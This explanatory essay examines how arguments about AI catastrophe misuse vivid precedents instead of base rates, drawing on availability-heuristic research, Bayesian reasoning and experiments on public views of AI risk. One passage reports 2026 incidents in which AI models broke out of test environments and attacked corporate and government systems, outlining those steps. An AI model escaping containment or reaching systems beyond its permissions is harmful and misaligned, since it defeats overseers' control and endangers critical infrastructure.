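# Vivid precedents and base rates in arguments about AI catastrophe

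## Two ways of arguing from the past

People who argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often reason from history in one of two ways. Some cite a precedent, a single past event offered as a guide to what AI will do. Others look for a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind. Precedents are easy to find and remember, but finding a base rate requires deciding which cases belong together and then counting them. Most of the public argument over AI, on both sides, relies on precedents.

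In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, he had in mind an AI-powered attack on an energy system that causes a huge brownout. The world could recover from it, but its leaders would take notice.

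A common reply to warnings like Hinton's is that people once feared coffee too. Rulers banned the drink repeatedly, starting in Mecca in 1511, according to Conversable Economist's *When coffee was the newly introduced good under attack* (2019). The pseudonymous blogger algon33, in *The doomers were right*, attributes the comparison with AI to Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger from AI seriously, complained in an essay on Astral Codex Ten that he kept meeting the same argument with different examples, that because some past worry did not come true, his won't either.

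Other writers generalise from the past. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, argues that an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic" comes with any new technology. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, takes comfort from technology's history of making lives better. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the fear of AI with decades of failed forecasts of ruinous war. These writers make claims about how often alarms prove false, and they support them mostly with a string of examples.

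### The terms, in the case of car insurance

Suppose an eighteen-year-old applies for car insurance. His cousin wrote off a car on an icy bridge last winter, so his mother expects him to crash too. The cousin's crash is a precedent. The insurer ignores it and uses a reference class, the set of past cases from which one takes a base rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also use car insurance as an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where the class might be drivers who live in the same city, and an analyst who knows the applicant's age or type of car can narrow it further.

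If 8 of every 100 such drivers had an accident last year, the base rate is 8 percent a year. The 100 is the denominator, the number of occasions on which the event could have happened, and without it the 8 is only a count. For this applicant, the 8 percent serves as a prior, the probability a person gives to a statement before considering the evidence specific to the case. If he turns out to have two speeding fines, the insurer will raise its estimate above 8 percent.

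An insurer who forecasts a young man's accident risk from the records of similar drivers takes the outside view. His driving instructor takes the inside view if she forecasts from the details of his case, such as how he has braked and taken bends over twenty hours of lessons. She knows things about his driving that the insurer's records don't contain, but she may not know how often people who drive like him crash.

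Car insurance is an easy case because nobody seriously disputes that other drivers are the right comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasts on a spectrum. For a coin toss, the past is a highly reliable guide. For car accidents, the estimate might shift by 20 percent or so depending on the data chosen, which insurers can tolerate. For political events, it is much less clear which past events to use as a comparison (the reference class problem), and for human extinction caused by AI, they think no suitable comparison exists. Others disagree, and the dispute over which past events to compare AI with underlies much of the disagreement about the size of the risk.

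### Four outcomes under one word

Before asking how often something has happened, one has to say what the something is. The debate runs together at least four outcomes.

The mildest kind of AI catastrophe is a serious accident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, proposes graded definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury or property damage. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Hinton's blackout would probably count as a disaster, but because he expects the world to recover, it would have to qualify through deaths or serious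 harm to communities rather than irreversible damage to the grid.

In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of all humans within five years.

Lasting loss of control need not involve any deaths. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues described AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, uses the same definition. The second half of the definition matters most because, as *Signals in the Noise* notes, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails is technically out of control as well. One practitioner interviewed for the paper complained that the phrase covers a "very wide spectrum".

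Extinction means the end of the species, or close to it. The tournament set the threshold at a world population below 5,000. Some writers prefer the broader term "existential catastrophe", which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves argues against equating the two, partly because humanity will die out eventually in any case.

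For convenience, the term AI catastrophe covers mass death and lasting loss of human control caused by AI. Extinction is the extreme case and needs its own name, because people assign it much lower probabilities. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe (in the sense of mass death) by 2100 at 12 percent and of extinction at 3 percent. Among superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, the medians were 2.13 and 0.38 percent. Confusing the figures for catastrophe and extinction introduces an error of a factor of four to six, about as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters on the chance of catastrophe.

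Hinton has made forecasts about three of the four. He expects the blackout by the end of 2027. In 2025 he put the chance of AI eventually taking control from humans at 10 to 20 percent, as TechSpot reported. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, asked him whether AI could exterminate mankind, and he saw "a significant chance of that". The headline's comparison to Chernobyl fits only the blackout, but the article also includes his answer about extermination.

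The coffee reply is just as loose. The kings and queens who disliked coffee houses feared revolution, and a false alarm about revolution is quite different from one about human extinction. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is more careful. He argues specifically against predictions of extinction, the probability of which Alexander has put at between one in five and one in three. He also distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom".

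### What a past case can show

People may cite a past case to show that something is possible, how it happens, or how often it happens. One case can strongly support a claim about how something happens, but it gives only a little support to a claim that it is possible and almost none to a claim about its frequency.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a story from physics to argue that experts who call superintelligent AI impossible may be wrong. Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible, and less than twenty-four hours later Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander liked this argument when he first met it, but later noticed, uncomfortably, that it has the same form as the coffee argument he despises. He concludes that an existence proof refutes only people who claim absolute certainty, and few do. Knowing that someone won last week's lottery gives this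 week's ticket-holder no reason to expect a win.

Cases of the "how" kind are more useful. Hinton's worry about the power grid draws on the hacking incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the systems of companies and governments. These incidents show the steps of a possible attack: a model gets out, finds a way into a system it was never meant to touch, and interferes with it. Air-crash investigators learn from single crashes in the same way. The next question is whether the same steps could be taken again, which for power stations is a matter of engineering and security that people can check. The incidents alone don't show how often a model breaks out when it has the opportunity, because working that out also requires counting the test runs in which nothing happened.

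The coffee reply can reassure people only if it implies that worries of this sort are usually baseless. Nobody would dispute the weaker claim that a worry can turn out to be baseless.

### What one example is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. The rule is:

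posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false.

If one car in five on a used-car lot has a hidden engine fault, and 60 percent of faulty engines knock compared with 10 percent of sound ones, then a buyer who hears a knock should put the probability of a fault at 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, which raises the odds of a fault from 1:4 to 6:4. Counting gives the same result: of 100 cars, 12 of the 20 faulty ones knock and 8 of the 80 sound ones do, so 12 of the 20 knocking cars are faulty. If knocking were equally common in both kinds of engine, the ratio would be 1 and the knock would tell the buyer nothing about whether the car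 was faulty.

A hand-picked example is close to that last situation. Alexander illustrates this with the war in Ukraine. Suppose a hundred factors matter about as much as the quality of each army's tanks, and someone who wants to show that Russia will win reports that Russia has good tanks. Even if the sides were evenly matched, Russia would be ahead on at least one of the hundred, and a person looking for that advantage would find it, so the report should barely change anyone's estimate of who will win. It would be slightly stronger evidence if the speaker had come across the fact by chance, because the fact would then be something like a random sample of the hundred.

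The same reasoning applies to alarms, and a little arithmetic shows how strong the effect is. Imagine two possible histories. In one, 80 percent of past alarms proved false; in the other, 50 percent did. A sceptic searches the record for a false alarm and presents it. If the record holds *N* independent alarms and a share *q* of them were false, the chance that the sceptic finds at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. The likelihood ratio, comparing the first history with the second, depends on how many alarms there were to search:

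| Alarms available to search | Chance of finding a false one if 80% were false | Chance if 50% were false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 1.60 |
| 2 | 96% | 75% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 96.9% | 1.03 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

If alarms prove false either 80 percent or 50 percent of the time, a sceptic with twenty to choose from would find a false one like coffee under either history. A false alarm drawn at random favours the 80 percent history, but only by a likelihood ratio of 1.6, however long the record is. Someone who starts out thinking the two histories equally likely should give the next alarm a 65 percent chance of proving false. One random draw that comes up false raises that to about 68 percent, while one hand-picked false alarm from a long record leaves it at 65.

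The same limit applies to examples used by people who fear AI. Alexander answers the coffee example with tobacco, which killed on a large scale, and leaded petrol, which poisoned children, after people had worried too little about either. These cases show that the other side's list is incomplete, but they are no better evidence that warnings are usually right than coffee is that warnings are usually wrong. To use such examples properly, he writes, a person would have to establish whether baseless panics or ignored dangers are more common. He places the prospects of doing so somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

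The table also shows the limits of this point. When there are only one or two comparable cases, an advocate has hardly any choice of examples, so a picked example is nearly as strong evidence as a random one. If a motivated person searches a long record for a false alarm and finds none, that is strong evidence that false alarms are rare.

Alexander also considers the defence that the speaker means the single example as a reminder of similar cases. The coffee example is supposed to remind listeners of the scares over marijuana and violent video games, and the Rutherford example of other experts who wrongly called something impossible. Listeners then judge from memory how often such cases occur. That would be a reasonable way to argue if people's memories were a fair sample of what happened.

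## How memorable events distort judgments of frequency

In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works, because people meet common things more often and so recall them more easily. A man who wants to estimate the divorce rate in his town can get a rough but usable answer by thinking through his acquaintances. But he will overestimate it if something other than frequency makes divorces easy to recall, for example if he has just joined a support group for divorced fathers.

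### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, reported ten studies with about 1,500 participants. In one, they asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as words that begin with K. But people find it easier to think of "kitchen" than of "ask". Of the 152 people, 105 judged the first position more common for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that it was twice as common. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

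Tversky and Kahneman played people a recorded list of 39 names. Nineteen were very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon, and twenty were less famous people of the other sex, such as Lana Turner. Listeners asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. A separate group of 99 judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

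Both results have limits. Only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and Tversky and Kahneman chose five of those eight. Someone who answered "first" for every consonant would usually be right, so the study shows that the heuristic can fail but not how often. In the names study, the true difference was one name in a list of 39, so a slight bias was enough to produce the wrong answer.

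The names study also leaves the mechanism unclear. Listeners may have noticed that the famous names came to mind easily, which is what Tversky and Kahneman meant, or they may have counted the names they could recall, most of which were famous. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) tested these explanations against each other. They asked half of a group of forty students at a German university to describe occasions when they had behaved assertively, and the other half to describe occasions when they had behaved unassertively. Each student described either six or twelve occasions, then rated their own assertiveness. Describing twelve assertive occasions should make students feel more assertive if they judge by the number of examples, but less assertive if they judge by ease, because twelve are hard to recall. Students who described six assertive occasions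 rated themselves 6.3 out of 10 on average, and those who described twelve rated themselves 5.2. Among students who described unassertive occasions, those who described twelve rated themselves as more assertive than those who described six.

The difference was only marginally significant, but a second experiment with 158 students produced the same pattern. In a third, participants heard distracting music that they could blame for the difficulty. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) report that these participants based their judgments on the number of examples and felt more assertive after giving twelve.

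Researchers later ran hundreds of ease-of-retrieval studies, but the largest attempts to replicate the original have failed. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a team led by Yeager repeated twelve experiments in a nationally representative sample, and only this one, with 1,323 participants, failed to replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated it with 661 people and found no effect on assertiveness ratings.

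Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled the earlier studies and found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Replication Index reanalysed their data, giving larger studies more weight, and found an effect close to zero. Seven data points with fewer than ten people each had inflated the earlier estimate.

The two large replications deserve more weight than many small studies, so the claim that people base judgments on how easy it feels to recall examples now looks doubtful, at least for judgments about their own character. The claim may hold better where people have no settled opinion. In one set of studies with stronger results, people who recalled a few cheap products rated a shop as less expensive than people who had to recall many did.

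Researchers disagree about whether people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind or by which examples they recall. Either way, a famous disaster counts for too much in an argument from precedent, in the first case because it comes to mind quickly and in the second because people don't recall the ordinary cases.

### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose strokes. The students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many.

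The researchers then asked other participants to estimate the number of deaths a year from each cause. One group of 39 started from a benchmark, the 50,000 people who died each year in motor vehicle accidents. Their average estimates for eight of the causes were:

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
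| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Two separate errors produce these figures. The first is that people overestimated causes of death that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated more common ones. This error can occur without memorable events, for instance if people start from a middling number and adjust it too little.

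The other error appears when one compares causes that kill similar numbers of people. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but the participants' estimate for tornadoes was more than five times their estimate for lightning. They also thought homicide killed nearly as many people as stroke, which in fact killed eleven times as many. Their estimate for homicide was less than half the true number, and their estimate for stroke was about a twentieth of it. The popular claim that people overestimate dramatic risks is therefore true only relative to other common causes of death.

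Lichtenstein and her colleagues suspected that news coverage distorted people's estimates of how common different causes of death are. In 184 days of their local newspaper, they found 9.6 times as many reports of homicides as of suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death, and no reports of deaths from diabetes. In a 1979 follow-up study of two newspapers, Combs and Slovic found about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together, according to *Charting Death*. By Lichtenstein's figures, disease killed roughly 92 times as many people as homicide. Yudkowsky (2008) reports in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that the errors in people's estimates correlated with the slant of the coverage at 0.85 and 0.89.

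These correlations alone can't establish that newspapers cause the errors, because editors and readers may both find the same kinds of death interesting. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) checked the link with data from two later studies, in Germany (Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) and Switzerland (Pachur and colleagues, 2012). Pachur sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic ones and compared their true ranking with their ranking in the media and in people's estimates. The media gave too much prominence to dramatic causes in all three countries, but only the American participants of 1978 also ranked those causes too high.

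Pachur tested whether people misjudge dramatic and undramatic causes of death differently, using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two statistical models. The American estimates were about 8 times as probable if people do as if they don't. The German and Swiss estimates were each nearly 5 times as probable if they don't, and all three sets together were about 7 times as probable if they don't. In every country, the best predictor of people's estimates was the number of deaths they could recall among their relatives, friends and acquaintances.

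Pachur's method would miss an exaggeration that left the order of the causes unchanged, and the two European samples were small, with 45 and 85 people. Still, the results weaken the claim that people simply repeat the distortions in the news. People seem able to set news reports aside when they have better evidence. Most adults have such evidence about heart disease, because they have known someone who died of it. Hardly anyone has known someone who died in a reactor accident, and nobody has known someone who died in an AI catastrophe. People may have only news and stories to draw on for these events, so the German and Swiss results offer little reassurance about how people judge them.

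Telling people about the bias seems to do little good. Lichtenstein and her colleagues showed one group 19 pairs that earlier participants had badly misjudged, explained how memorability and media coverage could have misled them, and invited the group to improve on the earlier answers. On average, 53.8 percent of this group gave an answer closer to the truth than the earlier one, compared with 52.4 percent of a group that received no explanation. Some other methods look more promising. In one experiment, people did somewhat better when they had to try hard to list examples of each class before estimating its size. In another, breaking the question into parts improved the estimates. To estimate deaths on the road, for example, someone might start with a denominator, the number of car trips per year, and the chance of dying on any one trip.

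### Errors that resemble availability

People often use "availability bias" for any overreaction to a frightening event. Used this way, the term covers several different errors, and an argument that corrects one may not correct the others. A couple deciding whether to buy a house near a chemical plant are relying on availability if they think explosions are common because they can easily recall one.

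Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a case is. A vivid explosion may come to mind more easily, but things that aren't vivid can also come to mind easily, such as words that begin with K. Vividness can also mislead people about a risk without changing what they remember. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Those asked about the flight home alone offered an average of $17.19, while those asked about the entire trip offered $7.44, even though the second policy includes the first and so can't be worth less. A terrorist attack on a flight home is easier to picture than an attack at some point on a trip.

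Dread affects how bad a death seems, and it can do so without changing how many deaths people expect. The psychologist Paul Slovic, summarising a decade of surveys in 1987, found that people rate a technology as riskier if it could kill many at once and if those exposed have no control over it. The couple may know that the plant has never killed anyone and still refuse to live beside it. This need not be a mistake, since people can reasonably care about more than the expected number of deaths. Pachur makes a similar distinction and suggests that the media may affect how risky something feels even when it doesn't affect estimates of frequency.

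The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for cases in which strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and almost ignore how likely it is. A couple buying a house are neglecting probability if they would demand the same discount whether the yearly chance of an explosion was one in a thousand or one in a million. Better information about the frequency of explosions wouldn't help them, because they aren't taking frequency into account.

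Base-rate neglect is the failure to use a base rate that one already has. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman told one group that a set of descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that it came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that any given description belonged to an engineer should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first group, because the prior odds were 7 to 3 there and 3 to 7 in the second. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. Someone would make the same mistake if a surveyor told them how rarely a type of industrial plant explodes and they then judged the risk only by the rust on the pipes. Availability leads people to a wrong base rate when nobody has told them the right one.

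Timur Kuran and Sunstein described availability cascades in 1999. A cascade might begin when a few neighbours voice their fear of the plant. Others repeat it, and each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and more believable. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking callous, which makes the fear look unanimous. A cascade can start from a real danger or an imaginary one, so finding one doesn't settle whether the fear is justified. The same mechanism could also spread a reassuring story, such as the one about the coffee bans, but a listener who hears it from ten people has still heard of only one false alarm.

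### Disasters that nobody remembers

Tversky and Kahneman noted that seeing an overturned car makes a driver think an accident is more likely for a while. They also cited the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s and found the opposite error. Kates called these residents "prisoners of their experience". The residents seemed to worry only about floods up to the size of the largest they had recently lived through, and they had trouble imagining a worse one.

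People who judge a risk by their own experience can be too worried in one place and too calm in another. Suppose a thousand towns each have a 1 in 100 chance of a flood every year, and residents judge the risk by what has happened in their own town over the past thirty years. About 740 towns will have had no flood, and their residents will put the risk near zero. About 224 will have had one, and their residents will put the risk at 1 in 30, more than three times too high. Residents of the remaining 36 will have seen two or more floods and will be even more worried. The average estimate across all the towns is right, but nearly three-quarters of the towns underestimate the risk, and that share is larger for rarer disasters.

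In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in experiments with gambles that people who read a description of the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who learned the odds by drawing samples chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. This was partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. The finding helps explain how someone can fear tornadoes, which they hear about in the news, but neglect floods, which they have never seen.

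According to Yudkowsky, people decline flood insurance even when heavy subsidies bring the price far below its fair value. Dams and levees stop the small floods that would have kept residents alert, so the large floods that get through do more damage. In the studies he cites, floods became less frequent but so much more destructive that average yearly damage rose.

### An event that nobody has lived through

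Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, extends this reasoning to human extinction. If people treat the worst disaster they remember as the worst that can happen, they will tend to underestimate the risk of extinction, because humanity has never gone extinct. The closest precedent he mentions is the eruption of the Toba volcano about 75,000 years ago, which nobody remembers because it happened long before writing. On one reading of the genetic evidence, it left only a few thousand people alive.

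Yudkowsky also gives an example of how a record of safety can mislead. A financial instrument that earns $10 with 98 percent probability and loses $1,000 with 2 percent probability loses $10.20 on average. But an investor who holds it for twenty rounds has a 67 percent chance of seeing nothing but gains. Someone who has watched many technologies arrive without catastrophe may be in the investor's position, although the example can't show that he is. A long run of gains is also what a safe investment would produce. (With extinction there is the further difficulty that nobody would be left to remember one.)

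In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman had already identified a weak point in the inference from flood plains to extinction. They suggested that when an event seems too unusual for past cases to help, people judge its likelihood by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it. Films can supply such stories, and Tversky and Kahneman thought many readers would have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after watching a film about one. Nobody has lived through a takeover by machines, but millions of people have watched one in the *Terminator* films. Residents of a flood plain have no comparable supply of films about floods their town hasn't yet had. If fiction makes an AI catastrophe seem more likely through the availability heuristic, people may be too worried about AI rather than too calm.

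It is hard to tell from existing evidence whether fiction distorts people's estimates of the risk of extinction. In 2012, Pachur and his colleagues asked Swiss participants how many cases of each cause of death they could recall from the media, including films and novels as well as the news. The recalled cases did not predict the participants' estimates, which suggests that people can discount fiction when they judge frequency. But the participants could draw on deaths among people they knew, and someone asked about extinction has no such experience to draw on.

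Fiction may also raise some people's estimates of the risk and lower others'. Tversky and Kahneman thought that one compelling scenario can stop people from thinking of others. After watching a film in which an army of robots causes the catastrophe, one viewer may overestimate the chance of that story, while another may find it ridiculous and conclude that there is nothing to fear. Either viewer may never consider less cinematic possibilities, such as the gradual loss of human control over institutions that AI has come to run.

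Yudkowsky also warns about detailed stories, because adding details can only make a story less probable but often makes people believe it more. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in the following year. A second group, asked about a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break, gave a higher probability, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

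People tend to make the reverse mistake, underestimating the probability, when an outcome could come about in several ways. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent, and people tend to guess lower. This helps Yudkowsky's case, because extinction could happen in many ways. The same person could overestimate the chance of a robot uprising and underestimate the chance of extinction from all causes.

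The number of ways a catastrophe could happen matters only if each has an appreciable probability. Seven dangers with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to only about seven in a million, and psychology can't establish whether the dangers humanity faces are that unlikely. People who doubt the danger can also be taken in by a detailed story. Yudkowsky gives the example of a reassurance that depends on a United Nations commission developing a dangerous technology first, preventing its spread and maintaining its defences indefinitely. If three such conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only about 73 percent.

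Both sides can therefore accuse each other of availability bias. Sceptics can say that worried people have watched too many films, and worried people can say that sceptics have never seen a disaster of this size. Researchers can partly test these accusations by showing people stories about AI and measuring whether their estimates of the risk change. Even a clear result would show only how people form their estimates, and an estimate influenced by a film may still be correct.

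## What moves the public's view of AI risk

Researchers have tested how stories, headlines and arguments about AI change people's opinions, with samples ranging from 89 people at a lecture to more than 10,000 online. They measured three things that are easy to confuse. Concern is how serious or frightening a danger seems to someone, stated probability is the chance they give it, and policy support is what they want governments to do about it. After news of a plane crash, for example, a nervous flyer may feel more afraid but give the same odds of a crash as before and see no need for new safety rules.

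### Concern

Researchers tested whether vivid stories worry people more by writing pairs of short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. In the United States, Britain and Australia, 1,794 people each read one story and rated their concern about AI before and after. Both kinds of story raised concern, but the single-victim stories raised it by only about 0.06 points more on the rating scale.

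The researchers conclude that the vividness of the stories fully explains this small difference. They write in the text that readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, but in a figure caption that readers found them less vivid. Their statistical analysis fits the text better, because if the single-victim stories had been less vivid, the analysis would imply that vividness makes people calmer, which is hard to believe. The analysis can't show that vividness caused the concern, because the same readers rated both and people who were already alarmed may have found the stories more vivid.

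The researchers built on the identified-victim effect, the finding that people respond more strongly to one identified person in need than to others. This effect now looks doubtful. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* reports a replication of an influential 2005 study by Kogut and Ritov. The combination of a single victim and identifying details explained about 6 percent of the variation in people's responses in the original study and none in the replication.

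The most compelling AI story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was a hypothetical story about the future, while the others came from news reports. This result is consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that people judge unprecedented events by how easily they can construct a story, although one story is thin evidence for it.

In another experiment, for a master's dissertation, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read versions of an article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version emphasized the danger, one emphasized promising ways to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings the most and the hopeful one the least. Among people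 who read the fearful article, 9 percent gave the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which offset some of its effect. The student wrote only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain part of the result. The student also acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

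A third experiment, a survey of 3,165 Americans in May 2024, dealt with everyday harms rather than catastrophe. Some people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education, others read a matching article on its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the benefits article made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.40 points more positive, and the risks article made them 0.80 points more negative. The risks article also moved people 0.67 points towards thinking that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while the benefits article moved them 0.24 points the other way.

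These are large effects for one short article, but the design may have exaggerated them. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than thirty seconds on an article, but could not apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read. The people left in the article groups were therefore probably more attentive than the control group. Because each article covered several topics, the experiment also can't show which of them changed people's minds.

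### Stated probability

People can become more worried without thinking a catastrophe any more likely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came closer to measuring how likely people think one is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Each participant saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none.

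In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, with 4,800 Americans, the increase was 0.25 points on the same scale and 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The 0.31-point increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

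It is unclear whether this was a change in perceived probability. The capability question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone could become convinced that AI is capable of wiping out humanity and still think it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the main text, they report how the catastrophe headlines affected the perceived likelihood of present harms, but not the perceived likelihood of catastrophe itself.

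Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In their second experiment, people who saw headlines about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction. In the third, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. They conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair, though both experiments measured the effect of a few headlines rather than years of news coverage.

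Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes them as "much more worried about present risks". But participants were asked about capability, likelihood and impact rather than worry, and people may worry more about an unlikely event if it would be terrible enough. They also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, perhaps because a scale that stops at 10 leaves too little room to express how much worse extinction would be than job losses.

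Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk was followed by about 35 minutes of discussion with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then by questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees could fill in the same anonymous survey, estimating the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

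About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

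The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved more because the arguments were new to them, or because people who know little about a subject are easier to sway. The survey doesn't show which. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support any conclusion. The survey had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree after an hour in which the main speaker argued that AI could kill everyone. The share who were very or completely confident in their answers rose from 17 to 28 percent, and confidence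 rose most among newcomers.

The 50.5 percent average before the talk is far above the 16.2 percent mean that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question (their median was 5 percent). The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and, unlike the researchers, was asked to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. AI had also advanced considerably since the researchers answered. The Harvard average is therefore weak evidence of what the public believes, and the change of about six points is more useful.

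### Support for policy

The article experiments also measured policy support. In the May 2024 experiment, the risks article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points out of 7, while the benefits article raised it by 0.24. (The same two figures appear in the results for the question about risks and benefits, so one pair may be a misprint.) The risks article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points and agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications by 0.31. The benefits article had no significant effect on either. The risks article's effect on views of regulation was about a quarter of its effect on people's expectations of AI, so much of the added worry did not turn into support for regulation.

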